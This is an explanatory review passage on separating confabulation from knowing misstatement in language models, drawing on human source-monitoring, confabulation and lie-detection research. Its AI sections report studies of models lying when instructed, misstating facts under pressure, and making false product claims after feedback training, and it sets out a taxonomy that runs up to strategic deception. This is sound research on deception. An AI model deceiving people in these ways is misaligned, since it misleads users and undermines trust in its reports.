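# Telling confabulation from knowing misstatement in language models with source-memory research

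## Two ways a model can say something false

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with no sign of doubt. Most people call this hallucination, a word that covers failures with little in common. A model confabulates when it has no answer to a question but produces one anyway. It may also give a false answer while internally representing the true one, usually because something in its instructions or training favours the falsehood. Researchers mostly call this lying, but *knowing misstatement* is more neutral because it leaves open whether a program can intend anything. Both failures can produce the same sentence, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the sentence.

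In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Suppose we had seen only the sentence "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July". The model could have come to produce it in at least four ways.

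The most likely explanation is that the model had no answer. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised one cannot work it out. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for models fresh from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training does not remove the habit of guessing because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never lowers the score. A wrong guess of this kind is a confabulation, a false statement produced without knowledge of the answer or awareness that it is false.

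A model can also have the right date available and still give the wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) calls this a semantic illusion, after a well-known trick question. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark. Similarly, a model that gives the wrong birthday when a question is worded one way and the right one when it is worded another way has made an error despite knowledge, and nothing suggests that the error was deliberate.

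In a third history, the model had the date but stated another because something rewarded the falsehood. Its instructions might have told it to protect the man's privacy by inventing a birthday. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case in which GPT-3.5 was told to lie about the capital of France and answered "New York City". Both are knowing misstatements, which are statements made while the speaker represents the opposite as true.

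Finally, the model might have learned 3 July from a web page that hundreds of other pages copied. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish such imitative falsehoods from lies because nobody can show that the model registers the error. They fit the definition of confabulation in that the model lacks the right answer, but the fit is somewhat awkward because the model did not make up the wrong one. A model that guesses may give a different date each time, while one that learned a common mistake will repeat it consistently, so any test that looks for inconsistent answers will miss the error.

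The word confabulation comes from clinical medicine, where patients with certain brain lesions give plausible, confident and wrong explanations of their own behaviour. Following the philosopher William Hirstein, *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stresses that these patients are not lying, because they believe what they say. It also cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which healthy people gave reasons for their choices that did not match how they had chosen. Human memory research has tools for studying such errors, above all from work on source monitoring, which is how people judge where a memory came from. Whether these tools carry over to models is an open question, because belief is less familiar in a model than in a patient.

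### False, represented as false, meant to deceive

Discussions of lying machines tend to conflate three conditions that philosophers separated long ago: the statement is false, the speaker internally represents it as false, and the speaker intends to deceive. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true. Someone who sincerely reports weapons that do not exist has said something false without lying.

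Whether lying requires an intention to deceive is more contested, and the encyclopedia describes a lasting split among philosophers. Those who think it doesn't cite cases like a frightened witness who gives false testimony against all the evidence, expecting nobody to believe it, and still seems to be lying.

Researchers who test models have mostly avoided having to establish intent. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, include intent in their definition but do not check for it. Instead, they use scenarios, such as a press statement, in which a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave intent out, noting that "intention" has no clear definition for a language model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, also leave it out and study only "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false.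 Because this definition depends on what the model believes, a knowing falsehood can turn out to be true, as with Sartre's prisoner.

It seems right to leave intent out of a test, because evidence about what a model represents is already hard to get. But a model that writes a novel, or plays a flat-earther at the user's request, produces many sentences whose opposite it represents as true. A test without an intent condition must therefore be limited to settings where the answer counts as a sincere assertion. Ren and colleagues exclude obvious role-play for much the same reason.

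The knowledge condition needs just as much care. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of hallucination as one minus the probability of a true answer, and defines the probability of lying the same way, but for a model that has an instruction or incentive to lie. The second formula measures lying only when the model can answer the question. Otherwise, it counts a confabulation as a lie because of the instruction or incentive in the prompt.

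### Indifference to truth

Some false statements fit neither description well. Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, argued that the liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to avoid it: "It is impossible for someone to lie unless he thinks he knows the truth." The bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, though he hides this. He says whatever suits his purpose, so he may well be right by accident.

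A model that guesses birthdays because guessing scores well looks rather like this, as does the student bluffing through a written exam to whom Kalai and colleagues compare it. Some philosophers go further and hold that an agnostic who asserts something without qualification is lying, a view cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) quantified Frankfurt's idea in *Machine Bullshit*. For each of many statements, they record the probability *p* that the model assigns to its being true in a multiple-choice question, and the model's explicit claim *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. An *r* near +1 means the claims follow the model's own estimates, which is sincerity, while an *r* near −1 means they systematically invert them, which is lying. If *r* is near zero, the claims bear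 little relation to the estimates and the index approaches 1.

They applied it to Llama-3-8b, acting as an assistant that answers questions about products in a simulated shop. They tested the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people like. When the assistant had no information about a feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it still made the claim in 11.8% of cases before and 67.9% after. The model's claims had stopped depending on the facts, although it had not become much more confused about them.

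I would be wrong to treat this as a third box beside the other two.

Indifference describes how a model answers across many questions, while confabulation and knowing misstatement describe single answers. In the shop, one indifferent policy produces both. A claim about a feature on which the assistant had no information is close to a confabulation. The same claim about a feature that its data listed as missing is a knowing misstatement, at least if clear evidence in the prompt counts as belief, as it does for Hollinsworth and colleagues.

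### A taxonomy by origin

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, sort misleading outputs by how far a goal produced them. In their example, a model tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement. The model may lack accurate information; it may have contrary evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement; or the falsehood may serve an objective the model has, such as keeping the user engaged. They call deception *behavioural* when it is a by-product of training. To call it *strategic*, they ask for evidence that the model has an objective, that it represents misleading the listener as a way to advance that objective, and that the output was selected on that basis.

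This distinction is different from the one between confabulation and knowing misstatement. The agreeable model in the middle case counts as behavioural, yet it may represent the opposite of what it states. Shi and colleagues say that such models can encode correct answers internally while giving false outputs. A model can therefore knowingly misstate something without scheming, so evidence of a knowing misstatement is not enough to show a scheme.

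Their taxonomy also covers what the output misrepresents (facts, confidence, reasoning, sources, abilities and, for strategic deception only, promises and goals) and how (fabrication, omission, or true statements that mislead). All 50 benchmarks in their survey test fabrication, nine test omission, and only three address misleading true statements. Nearly all the evidence on whether models lie therefore concerns outright false statements.

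### How a model arrives at an answer

In the strict sense, a language model is a function. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes it as taking a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returning a probability for each possible next token. A surrounding program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and calls the function again until the reply is complete. Because the draw is partly random, the same question can produce the answer 3 July one time and 15 June the next.

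A model's answer can draw on information from its weights or its context window. The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed during a conversation. They store memorised facts, such as a person's birthday. The context window holds the text in front of the model, including instructions, documents and its own earlier replies. The difference matters for testing because an outsider can read the context but not the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues used this difference by putting invented facts in the prompt, so that any departure from them had to be a lie rather than a gap in knowledge.

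Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. But a probe could score well by learning the property itself, even if the model doesn't represent it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using true and false statements about animals. On the trained Llama-3.1-8B, four kinds of probe separated the statements perfectly. On the same network with random weights, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, about the level of guessing.

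Those scores are AUROC values, the usual measure for detectors. The AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. It measures only ranking, so a detector that gave every lie 0.98 and every honest statement 0.97 would have a perfect AUROC, but its scores would be useless as probabilities. Useful probabilities require calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and how often the answer is right. If a model is calibrated, about seven in ten of the birthdays it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

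### Whether a model believes anything

A knowing misstatement requires something like belief, and some philosophers deny that models have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the most sweeping case in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, only the speaker's intention determines whether the sentence is about an animal or sports equipment. They argue that all language depends on intention in this way, that models lack the required intentions, and that model outputs therefore have no literal meaning. If they are right, a model cannot lie because it never states anything.

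Shanahan's objection is milder. His earlier paper, *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), argued that a bare model does not "really" know anything, because fundamentally it predicts sequences. He later explained that he meant this as advice about how to use words. In his view, "belief" normally applies to creatures that can check whether a pot is full and change their minds, and the word becomes less misleading for AI systems as they gain vision, tools and bodies.

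*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a short argument for the other side: models know that Paris is the capital of France, knowledge is a kind of belief, so models have beliefs. The paper also points out a weakness in this argument, which is that a system can represent something without believing it, because only beliefs are held to a standard of truth. For example, a model presumably also represents what a flat-earther would answer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) therefore proposes conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

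A working definition of belief is enough for testing. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressured to lie. They ask three times in neutral terms, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for attributing a belief: clear evidence in the context, the answer the model gives once the incentive is removed, or training in which the model could have succeeded only by learning the fact. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that people can gain knowledge from model outputs. A tester can take those outputs in their ordinary meaning and check whether they change when falsehood is rewarded.

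The definition is useful only if a model's answers to different questions have something in common. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the forecasting of social science experiments. From some of a model's replies they inferred a single number for each case, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the other replies. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, on a measure that extends AUROC beyond yes-or-no outcomes. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. These tasks involve judgement under uncertainty, and recalling a birthday may work differently, but the result makes it hard to dismiss belief as a figure of speech for strong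 models.

### Why the difference matters

The two kinds of falsehood need different remedies. A model that lacks the answer needs information or needs to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to stop penalising abstention. Information may not be enough. Kim and colleagues found that confabulations were the hardest errors to correct even with outside knowledge, while a change of wording often corrected slips. A model that contradicts what it represents as true already has the information, so the remedy is to change the incentive in the prompt or the training that rewarded the falsehood.

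Ren and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the remedy for one kind of false statement does not fix the other. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

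## How people judge where a memory came from

A witness who says that the defendant had a knife may have seen it, heard about it afterwards or made it up. If there was no knife, a witness who picked up the detail from someone else's account is honestly mistaken, while one who invented it to get the defendant convicted is lying. Both say the same thing, but they differ in where they got the detail and whether they know its source. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how people judge where their memories came from, and their findings suggest a way to tell these two witnesses apart.

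### Memories without labels

In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out to explain how people distinguish memories of what they perceived from memories of what they only thought or imagined, and why they sometimes confuse the two. They called making this distinction reality monitoring. In 1993, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended the theory to sources of every kind, including whether someone read a story in a tabloid or a news magazine, and called the broader theory the source monitoring framework.

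The central claim of Johnson and Mitchell's *Source Monitoring* is that memories carry no label of origin, so people infer where a memory came from by comparing its features with what they expect of memories from different sources. These features include sensory details such as colour or pitch, the place and time of the event, its meaning, and the emotions it aroused. They also include traces of cognitive operations, the mental work of reasoning something out or building up an image. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of mental work.

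Simons, Garrison and Johnson quote reasons people have given for judging a memory real or imagined in *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring*. One person inferred that a memory was real because "I can remember what the dentist's office looked like". Another identified a memory as imagined by recalling the train of thought behind it.

These rules of thumb work only on average, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People also add to what they hear without noticing. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher, they often remember hearing that he broke it. Johnson and Mitchell stress that the same process produces both correct and mistaken attributions, so a mistake may well feel like any other memory.

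People also treat missing features as evidence. They tend to assume they would remember making something up, so if a memory has no traces of mental work, they conclude it came from outside. This rule fails when an idea came so easily that it left few traces.

The framework describes a quick judgement and a slower one, and one of Johnson and Mitchell's examples involves both. Suppose you remember Frank talking to Paul at a party. You can picture both men and the room, and you don't recall imagining the scene, so you conclude without deliberating that you saw it happen. Most everyday remembering stops there. But if the answer matters, you might think about what else you know about that weekend and remember that Frank was out of town. The vivid scene must then have come from somewhere else. Perhaps you saw the two men at a different party, or Paul described a conversation and you pictured it.

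This second stage can also go wrong, because you also have to infer where your memory that Frank was away came from. A train ticket with Frank's name on it would be better evidence. People check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences, and they make more source errors when they have to answer quickly or while doing something else.

### Confusing inner speech with real speech

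If people judge a memory's origin by its features, they should confuse imagined and perceived things more often when the two have similar features. In an experiment Johnson and two colleagues published in 1988, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to say later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice.

In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested the same idea by comparing print with sound. Their 45 participants, all native English speakers, studied 192 familiar word pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy". Another 96 pairs served as new items in the tests. On some trials, participants read or heard the whole pair. On others, the second word was missing and they had to supply it. After a beep, they said the complete pair aloud or silently. After each block of 24 pairs, they read or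 heard only the first words, mixed with 12 new ones. For each, they judged whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it or not met it before in the experiment.

A silently spoken "Hardy" is more like a heard "Hardy" than a printed one, so the theory predicts more confusion after listening than after reading. As predicted, participants judged the source of words they had supplied themselves much less accurately after listening (*d* = 1.11, where *d* measures a difference in standard deviations and 0.8 is conventionally large). For words they had perceived, accuracy was almost the same after listening and reading (*d* = 0.10).

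Weak memories cannot explain this result, because participants recognised the words they had supplied better than the words they had perceived (89.8% against 82.8%). The difference went the same way in the listening conditions. Participants remembered the word but lost track of where it came from. Any test that tries to identify false statements by their source depends on memory for content being separate from memory for origin.

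Speaking aloud improved source judgements, even though participants spoke both the words they came up with and the words they repeated. Garrison and colleagues suggest that planning to say a word you came up with takes more mental work than planning to repeat one, which would make the two kinds of memory easier to distinguish.

When participants got an imagined item wrong, they tended to say they had perceived it, and they made the opposite mistake less often when they got a perceived item wrong. The size of this difference is a little hard to interpret because the researchers counted misattributions as a share of all errors. Participants seldom called their own words new, so misattributions would make up a larger share of their errors on those words anyway. However, many earlier studies also found this externalisation bias. Some of them showed that people who wrongly "remember" an entirely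 new item more often attribute it to an outside source than to themselves.

### Honest lying

The term confabulation comes from patients who make far more serious errors about what is real. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* links their false memories, sometimes called "honest lying", to damage in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Patients describe events that never happened, and some act on what they say, for example by setting off by train for a job they held when young. Such behaviour is good evidence of sincerity, since someone only pretending to have the job would have little reason to catch the train. Patients also resist correction, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*.

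Garrison and colleagues discuss two source-monitoring explanations for confabulation. A patient may imagine something and take it for reality, which could produce the most bizarre confabulations. Or the patient may recall something real with too little information about its source, and so take it to be about the present. The train journey fits the second explanation because the job was real but ended long ago. Confabulating patients do show impaired reality monitoring, which supports the source-monitoring theory.

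There is more evidence on schizophrenia, a different condition in which patients often hear voices they generate themselves. Simons and colleagues surveyed 20 studies with 700 patients in total, and 19 of the studies reported impaired reality monitoring. In four of them, patients could still recognise which items they had met before. This suggests that people can lose track of where information came from without generally losing the information itself, though it does not show that confabulation arises the same way.

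The oldest rival account is that patients invent things to fill embarrassing gaps in memory. Bonhoeffer distinguished this "confabulation of embarrassment" from the spontaneous kind in 1901, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. The account predicts that patients will make up answers wherever their memory fails. But when researchers asked them what they did on 13 March 1985, or who was president of Mexico in 1975, they said they didn't know, as healthy people do. For this reason, *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* considers the gap-filling account disproved. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* accepts that gap-filling explains some of the false statements patients make in conversation, but not the confabulations they act on.

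When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, it filled a gap in its knowledge in the kind of case where confabulating patients admit they don't know. The comparison with patients is therefore weaker than the shared term "confabulation" suggests. It holds best for momentary, provoked confabulation, in which a question prompts a false answer.

Another account attributes confabulation to memory loss combined with damage to executive functions, the abilities used for planning and self-control. These functions sometimes recover at about the same time as the confabulation stops, which supports the account. But *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* points out that patients who act on their confabulations do no worse on executive tests than equally amnesic patients who don't confabulate.

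Some researchers think wishful thinking shapes what patients say. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* traces this idea to the observation that confabulations tend to be more pleasant than the truth. But patients also produce unpleasant ones, so wishes can explain at most some of the content.

Other accounts focus on time. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* uses the name "temporality theory" for the idea that confabulations are true memories that the patient has placed at the wrong time. In the reality filtering theory, part of the frontal lobe normally screens out memories that are irrelevant to the present, and patients act on old memories when this filter fails. Both theories fit the train journey about as well as source monitoring does, and they overlap with it, since knowing when something happened is part of knowing where a memory came from.

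No single account seems to cover every form of confabulation, but confabulation differs from lying on any account in which the patient sincerely takes the false content to be a memory or a fact. Only the version of gap-filling in which patients knowingly cover up their ignorance would bring confabulation close to lying, and that version has the most evidence against it.

### What liars remember about their lies

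A liar's source monitoring works, at least at first. Someone who makes up a knife as part of a lie knows that it came from their own imagination. *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth* explains why this knowledge should last. Keeping the story consistent with itself and with what other people know takes effort. The liar should remember this effort and, when the story later seems familiar, correctly trace the familiarity to the lie.

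Brain activity may not easily show whether a false statement is an honest memory error or a lie. In *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception*, Toglia, Schmuller and colleagues (2022) used lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "pillow", that often lead people to remember a word that wasn't there, in this case "sleep". They also had participants lie about the missing words. Activity in the prefrontal cortex was higher for both false memories and lies than for true memories.

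Some experiments support the idea that people remember the effort of lying. *The role of individual features of memory and impulsiveness* (Sergi, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Besken in which participants answered some general knowledge questions truthfully and others falsely. They expected to remember the true answers better but recalled more of the false ones.

How well people remember a lie seems to depend on the kind of lie. In *The truth about lying* (Vieira, 2012), participants falsely described objects they had never seen and falsely denied seeing objects they had studied. After 48 hours, they remembered the false descriptions well but were poor at remembering which objects they had falsely denied seeing. This roughly fits the effort account, because a liar has to make up details for a description but can deny seeing something in a word.

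Later researchers called this denial-induced forgetting. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023), in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, review studies in which people falsely denied details of a video, a set of pictures or a virtual reality scene. In the first experiments with videos, children and adults who had falsely denied details later forgot that they had talked about them. In *The impact of lying about a traumatic virtual reality experience on memory*, participants who had denied everything remembered discussing an average of 1.55 of the true details, compared with 2.29 for those who had told the truth (*d* = 0.88).

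These people had mostly forgotten the conversation rather than the event. The virtual reality study found slightly poorer memory for the scene itself, but the deniers might never have taken in the missing details, since they had to deny everything in the first memory test. Otgaar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who denied a detail four times recalled it less well than people who denied it once. Repeated denial may therefore weaken memory of the event, but the evidence is limited.

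*The effect of lying on memory in daily life* reports that lying impaired both source memory and destination memory, which is memory for whom one told something. The effect did not differ significantly between internal and external motives for lying. Truthful statements can also distort memory. In Vieira's experiment, participants who repeatedly and truthfully denied seeing a picture became more likely to remember having seen it.

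It is hard to expose liars by asking them about lies they have forgotten. Someone who no longer remembers denying something may sincerely say that the subject never came up. They are mistaken only about the conversation, and may still know the truth about what they denied.

### When an invention becomes a memory

Invented details are a more serious problem because people can come to believe them. In 1998, Ackil and Zaragoza showed children and adults a film clip and then asked them questions about it. Some questions were about things that weren't in the film, such as what a thief had stolen when nothing had been stolen. The researchers made one group answer every question, guessing if necessary, and told the other group not to guess. A week later, both groups said which details they had talked about and which they had seen in the film. Otgaar and colleagues report that those forced to guess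 claimed to have seen some of the things they had made up.

Chrobak and Zaragoza later had people invent whole events, starting two days after they watched a film. Participants had few false memories after one week, but after eight weeks they claimed to have seen their own inventions nearly 50% of the time. The delay may not account for all of this increase, because participants had to recognise events in the first test and recall them in the second.

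In the experiments in *Interviewing Witnesses*, adults made up answers under pressure, and the interviewer confirmed some as correct and responded neutrally to others. A week later, participants had false memories of things they had knowingly invented, and more of them for the answers the interviewer had confirmed.

The source monitoring framework explains this reasonably well. An invented story can be rich in detail. If its author later remembers the details but not inventing them, the story will seem like a memory of something that happened. Otgaar and colleagues give much the same explanation, that fabrications can feel like memories of real events.

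Psychologists call this procedure forced confabulation, but the participants knew they were guessing when they answered, so they were not confabulating in the sense used here. They were not clearly lying either, since they were following an instruction to guess and had no need to deceive the interviewer. Some became honestly mistaken only later.

People who deliberately deceive can also come to believe their own story. Otgaar and colleagues cite a study in which people who made up an alibi later developed false memories and left out things that had really happened. A suspect could therefore tell a lie in the first interview and repeat it in good faith at trial. Asking the suspect at trial where the story came from would reveal what they believe by then, which may differ from what they believed when they first told it.

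### Attribution and concealment

The simplest test would be to ask both witnesses from the start of this section how they know about the knife. Both might say that they saw it, one because she believes it and the other because the truth would expose her. The question can distinguish them only if the liar no longer has a reason to hide the answer. Researchers can arrange this in a laboratory by telling participants that the lying part of the experiment is over and asking for honest answers. Investigators can rarely assure a suspect as convincingly that telling the truth is safe.

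The interviewer should ask where a particular detail came from, because people who have made a false denial may not even remember the conversation. The question should come soon after the statement, before an invention can turn into a memory, and the interviewer should avoid confirming any of the answers. The test also needs to allow for people who made up an answer only because they were told to guess. They know where the answer came from and have no reason to hide it, so they should readily admit to guessing.

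Under this framework, a confabulator is wrong about where the content came from, while a liar knows where it came from and hides it. Once neither witness has anything to gain from the story, the confabulator should still say that she saw the knife, and the liar should say that she made it up.

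## What the content of a statement reveals in human testimony

A witness who has lied usually still has a reason to lie in court, so asking her where her story came from may achieve little. German courts faced this problem in child sexual abuse cases, which often come down to a child's word against an adult's. In 1954, the country's supreme court ruled that psychologists and psychiatrists could assess the credibility of such statements. These experts looked for signs of real experience in the account itself.

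Psychologists call their basic assumption the Undeutsch hypothesis, after one of these experts. It holds that a person's account of something they experienced differs in content and quality from an account of something they invented or imagined. This is too vague to test as it stands, because it doesn't specify which speakers or events it applies to. It also treats inventing and imagining alike. If lies and honest mistakes lack the same features, content may help identify false statements but can't show which of them are lies.

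### Signs of real experience

In the late 1980s, Günter Köhnken and Max Steller combined different experts' lists into one set of 19 criteria. In Criteria-Based Content Analysis, or CBCA, a trained judge reads a transcript and rates each criterion, often from 0 (absent) to 2 (strongly present). Each criterion counts in favour of truth when present, but its absence is not evidence of a lie, since an honest witness may be very young or bad at telling stories. *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers* (Maier, Niehaus and colleagues, 2018) gives the full list in five groups. The examples in this table come from an imaginary account of a street robbery.

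| Group | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General characteristics | Logical consistency; unstructured production; quantity of details | The witness starts with the knife and then goes back to the argument before it, but the parts fit together |
| Specific contents | Time and place; interactions; reproduced conversation; unexpected complications | The robber's phone rang and he stopped to silence it |
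| Peculiarities of content | Unusual details; superfluous details; details reported accurately but not understood; related outside associations; the witness's own state of mind; the perpetrator's state of mind | The robber wore one glove |
| Motivation-related content | Spontaneous corrections; admitting lack of memory; doubting one's own testimony; self-deprecation; pardoning the perpetrator | "No, it was his left hand. I can't remember how he left." |
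| Offence-specific elements | Details characteristic of the offence | The robber behaved as investigators know such robbers do |

Maier and colleagues give two reasons why a liar's account should lack these features. First, a liar has to invent what an honest witness can remember. People who invent an event tend to rely on a script, their general idea of how such events go, and few people's script for a robbery includes a ringing phone. Second, a liar has to appear honest, so he leaves out anything that might arouse suspicion, such as corrections and memory lapses. Researchers call the first 13 criteria cognitive, because they are hard to make up, and the next five motivational, because liars prefer to avoid them.

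Johnson and Raye's work on reality monitoring led to a second list of criteria, also called reality monitoring. The judge counts sensory information and details of place and time as signs of a real event, and cognitive operations as signs of an imagined one. In *Verbal Lie Detection*, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) give "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold that night" as an example of a cognitive operation. They note that people can learn to use this list in a few hours, while one recommended course in the full forensic procedure around CBCA lasts three weeks. But the reality monitoring list has no criterion for admitting a lapse of memory.

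### How well the criteria work

Both lists separate groups of true and invented accounts moderately well. Amado and colleagues pooled the CBCA studies in two meta-analyses, one of children's statements in 2015 and one of adults' in 2016. Vrij and colleagues report that truth tellers had higher total scores than liars, by *d* = 0.78 across 22 studies of children and *d* = 0.55 across 39 studies of adults. A meta-analysis of 40 reality monitoring studies also found *d* = 0.55. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, a *d* of 0.78 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 and a *d* of 0.55 to about 0.65.

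Individual criteria distinguish true from false statements less well than total scores do. In adults, the cognitive criteria had an average *d* of 0.29 and the motivational ones only 0.13. For the reality monitoring criteria, *d* ranged from 0.25 for details of place to 0.51 for details of time.

A court has to judge one statement rather than compare two groups. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) assesses CBCA for this purpose, using two meta-analyses by Oberlader and colleagues. The 2016 meta-analysis found a medium to large effect, and the 2021 one was markedly less positive. Even if the true effect is at the upper end of the estimates, a threshold that catches 95% of lies would also classify 75% of true statements as lies. A threshold that misclassifies only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

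Human judges may do even worse. Many studies report that CBCA classifies about 70% of statements correctly, but some of them used a statistical procedure to find the best way to combine the scores. Brennen and Magnussen cite an estimate that correcting for this would lower accuracy to about 58%. In a study by Sporer, 72 trainee officers in Scotland described an overnight military exercise, although half of them had never been on it. A rater trained in CBCA recognised 92% of the true accounts but only 28% of the lies. Overall, she was right about as often as two untrained raters (60% against 58%). Every CBCA criterion is treated as a sign of truth, so a judge who looks for them may find enough to believe almost any account.

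Scores also depend on factors unrelated to honesty. Older children score higher than younger ones, and a good interview brings out more detail than a poor one. Children coached on the criteria also score higher. The forensic procedure around CBCA is meant to allow for such influences, but Vrij and colleagues report that experts sometimes disagree about how much these influences matter.

Even when the criteria detect lies, they may not be detecting a missing memory. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which truth tellers and liars went on the same mission. The liars had to lie only about why they had gone, and the interviewer never asked about that. They could have described the whole mission truthfully, yet they still gave fewer details than the truth tellers, probably because liars prefer to keep their stories simple. A sincerely mistaken witness has no such reason to leave out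 details.

### Who decides which statements were true

Laboratory experimenters know who is lying, but researchers studying real abuse cases have to establish this from other evidence. A 2024 review of 36 field studies found that many had done so badly. In several, the experts who assessed the statement also decided whether the abuse had happened, often using some of the criteria being tested. If an expert believes a child because her account is detailed, the accounts classed as true will be more detailed whether or not detail indicates truth.

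*Sensory information in children's statements of sexual abuse* shows how hard such data are to interpret. It compares 62 statements that experts considered credible with 34 that they did not, and every CBCA criterion was more common in the credible ones. This would be strong evidence for the criteria if the experts had reached their verdicts without considering content. In an analysis of 138 expert evaluations in Germany, Steck and colleagues could reproduce all but four of the verdicts from the 19 criteria alone. This shows that experts rely on the criteria, but it can't show whether the criteria distinguish true statements from false ones.

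The review excluded 22 of the 36 studies because of doubts about the truth of the statements or other flaws in method. It rated 12 of the remaining 14 as sound. Akehurst and colleagues, for example, began with 176 English police cases and kept 31. To count an allegation as true, they required at least one strong piece of independent evidence, such as DNA, a video or a second witness, and at least three supporting indicators in all.

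The sound studies still support CBCA. Half of them dealt with child sexual abuse and half with other experiences, including childbirth, driving tests and traffic accidents. In both halves, most criteria had medium to large effects, but the effects varied widely between studies. Among the abuse studies, the standardised difference in total scores ranged from 0.59 in Utah to 2.66 in Italy. In the Italian study, the children whose allegations were supported by evidence were on average over a year older than the rest, which may have inflated the difference.

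The review also found that the meta-analyses included weak data. In one study, 15 women described giving birth and another 15 pretended to have done so. A statistical procedure with 18 variables sorted all 30 accounts correctly, which is not surprising with so many variables and so few accounts. Oberlader and colleagues converted this into an effect of 3.66, the largest in their meta-analysis. The reviewers consider 1.22 more realistic.

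### Adding sincere false memories

Nearly all this research compares true accounts with deliberate inventions, so we can learn little from it about witnesses who sincerely remember something that never happened. Because such a witness did not perceive the event, her account might lack the rich detail of a true one. But she isn't trying to hide anything, so she should admit gaps and correct herself as freely as a witness whose memory is accurate. If this is right, a false memory and a lie should differ mainly on the motivational criteria.

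The few earlier studies of false memories gave mixed results. One found that accounts of suggested events were as detailed as true ones but less coherent. In another, interviewers suggested false events to first graders over several interviews. Six criteria separated true from suggested accounts in the first interview, but only four did so in the fifth.

*Criteria-based Content Analysis of True and Suggested Accounts of Events* (Blandón-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments. The first used interviews with 28 adults whom other researchers had at least partly persuaded that they had once put Slime, a toy gel, in a teacher's desk. Judges using criteria-based content analysis (CBCA) gave their accounts of real school events an average score of 13.06 out of 32 and their accounts of the Slime prank 10.33. But for the 21 people who seemed to remember the prank fully, the averages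 were not reliably different, at 13.62 for the real events and 12.81 for the prank.

This experiment included no lies, and the real events were about two school years more recent than the supposed prank. In the second experiment, the researchers added deliberate fabrications and made all the events equally recent. In the first session, 76 students performed 23 tasks for 15 seconds each. The researchers had chosen three unusual tasks for later use: putting Play-Doh inside an odd-shaped box, sticking pins in a small scarecrow, and taking pictures of unusual animals. Each student performed only one of these, and the researchers varied which one.

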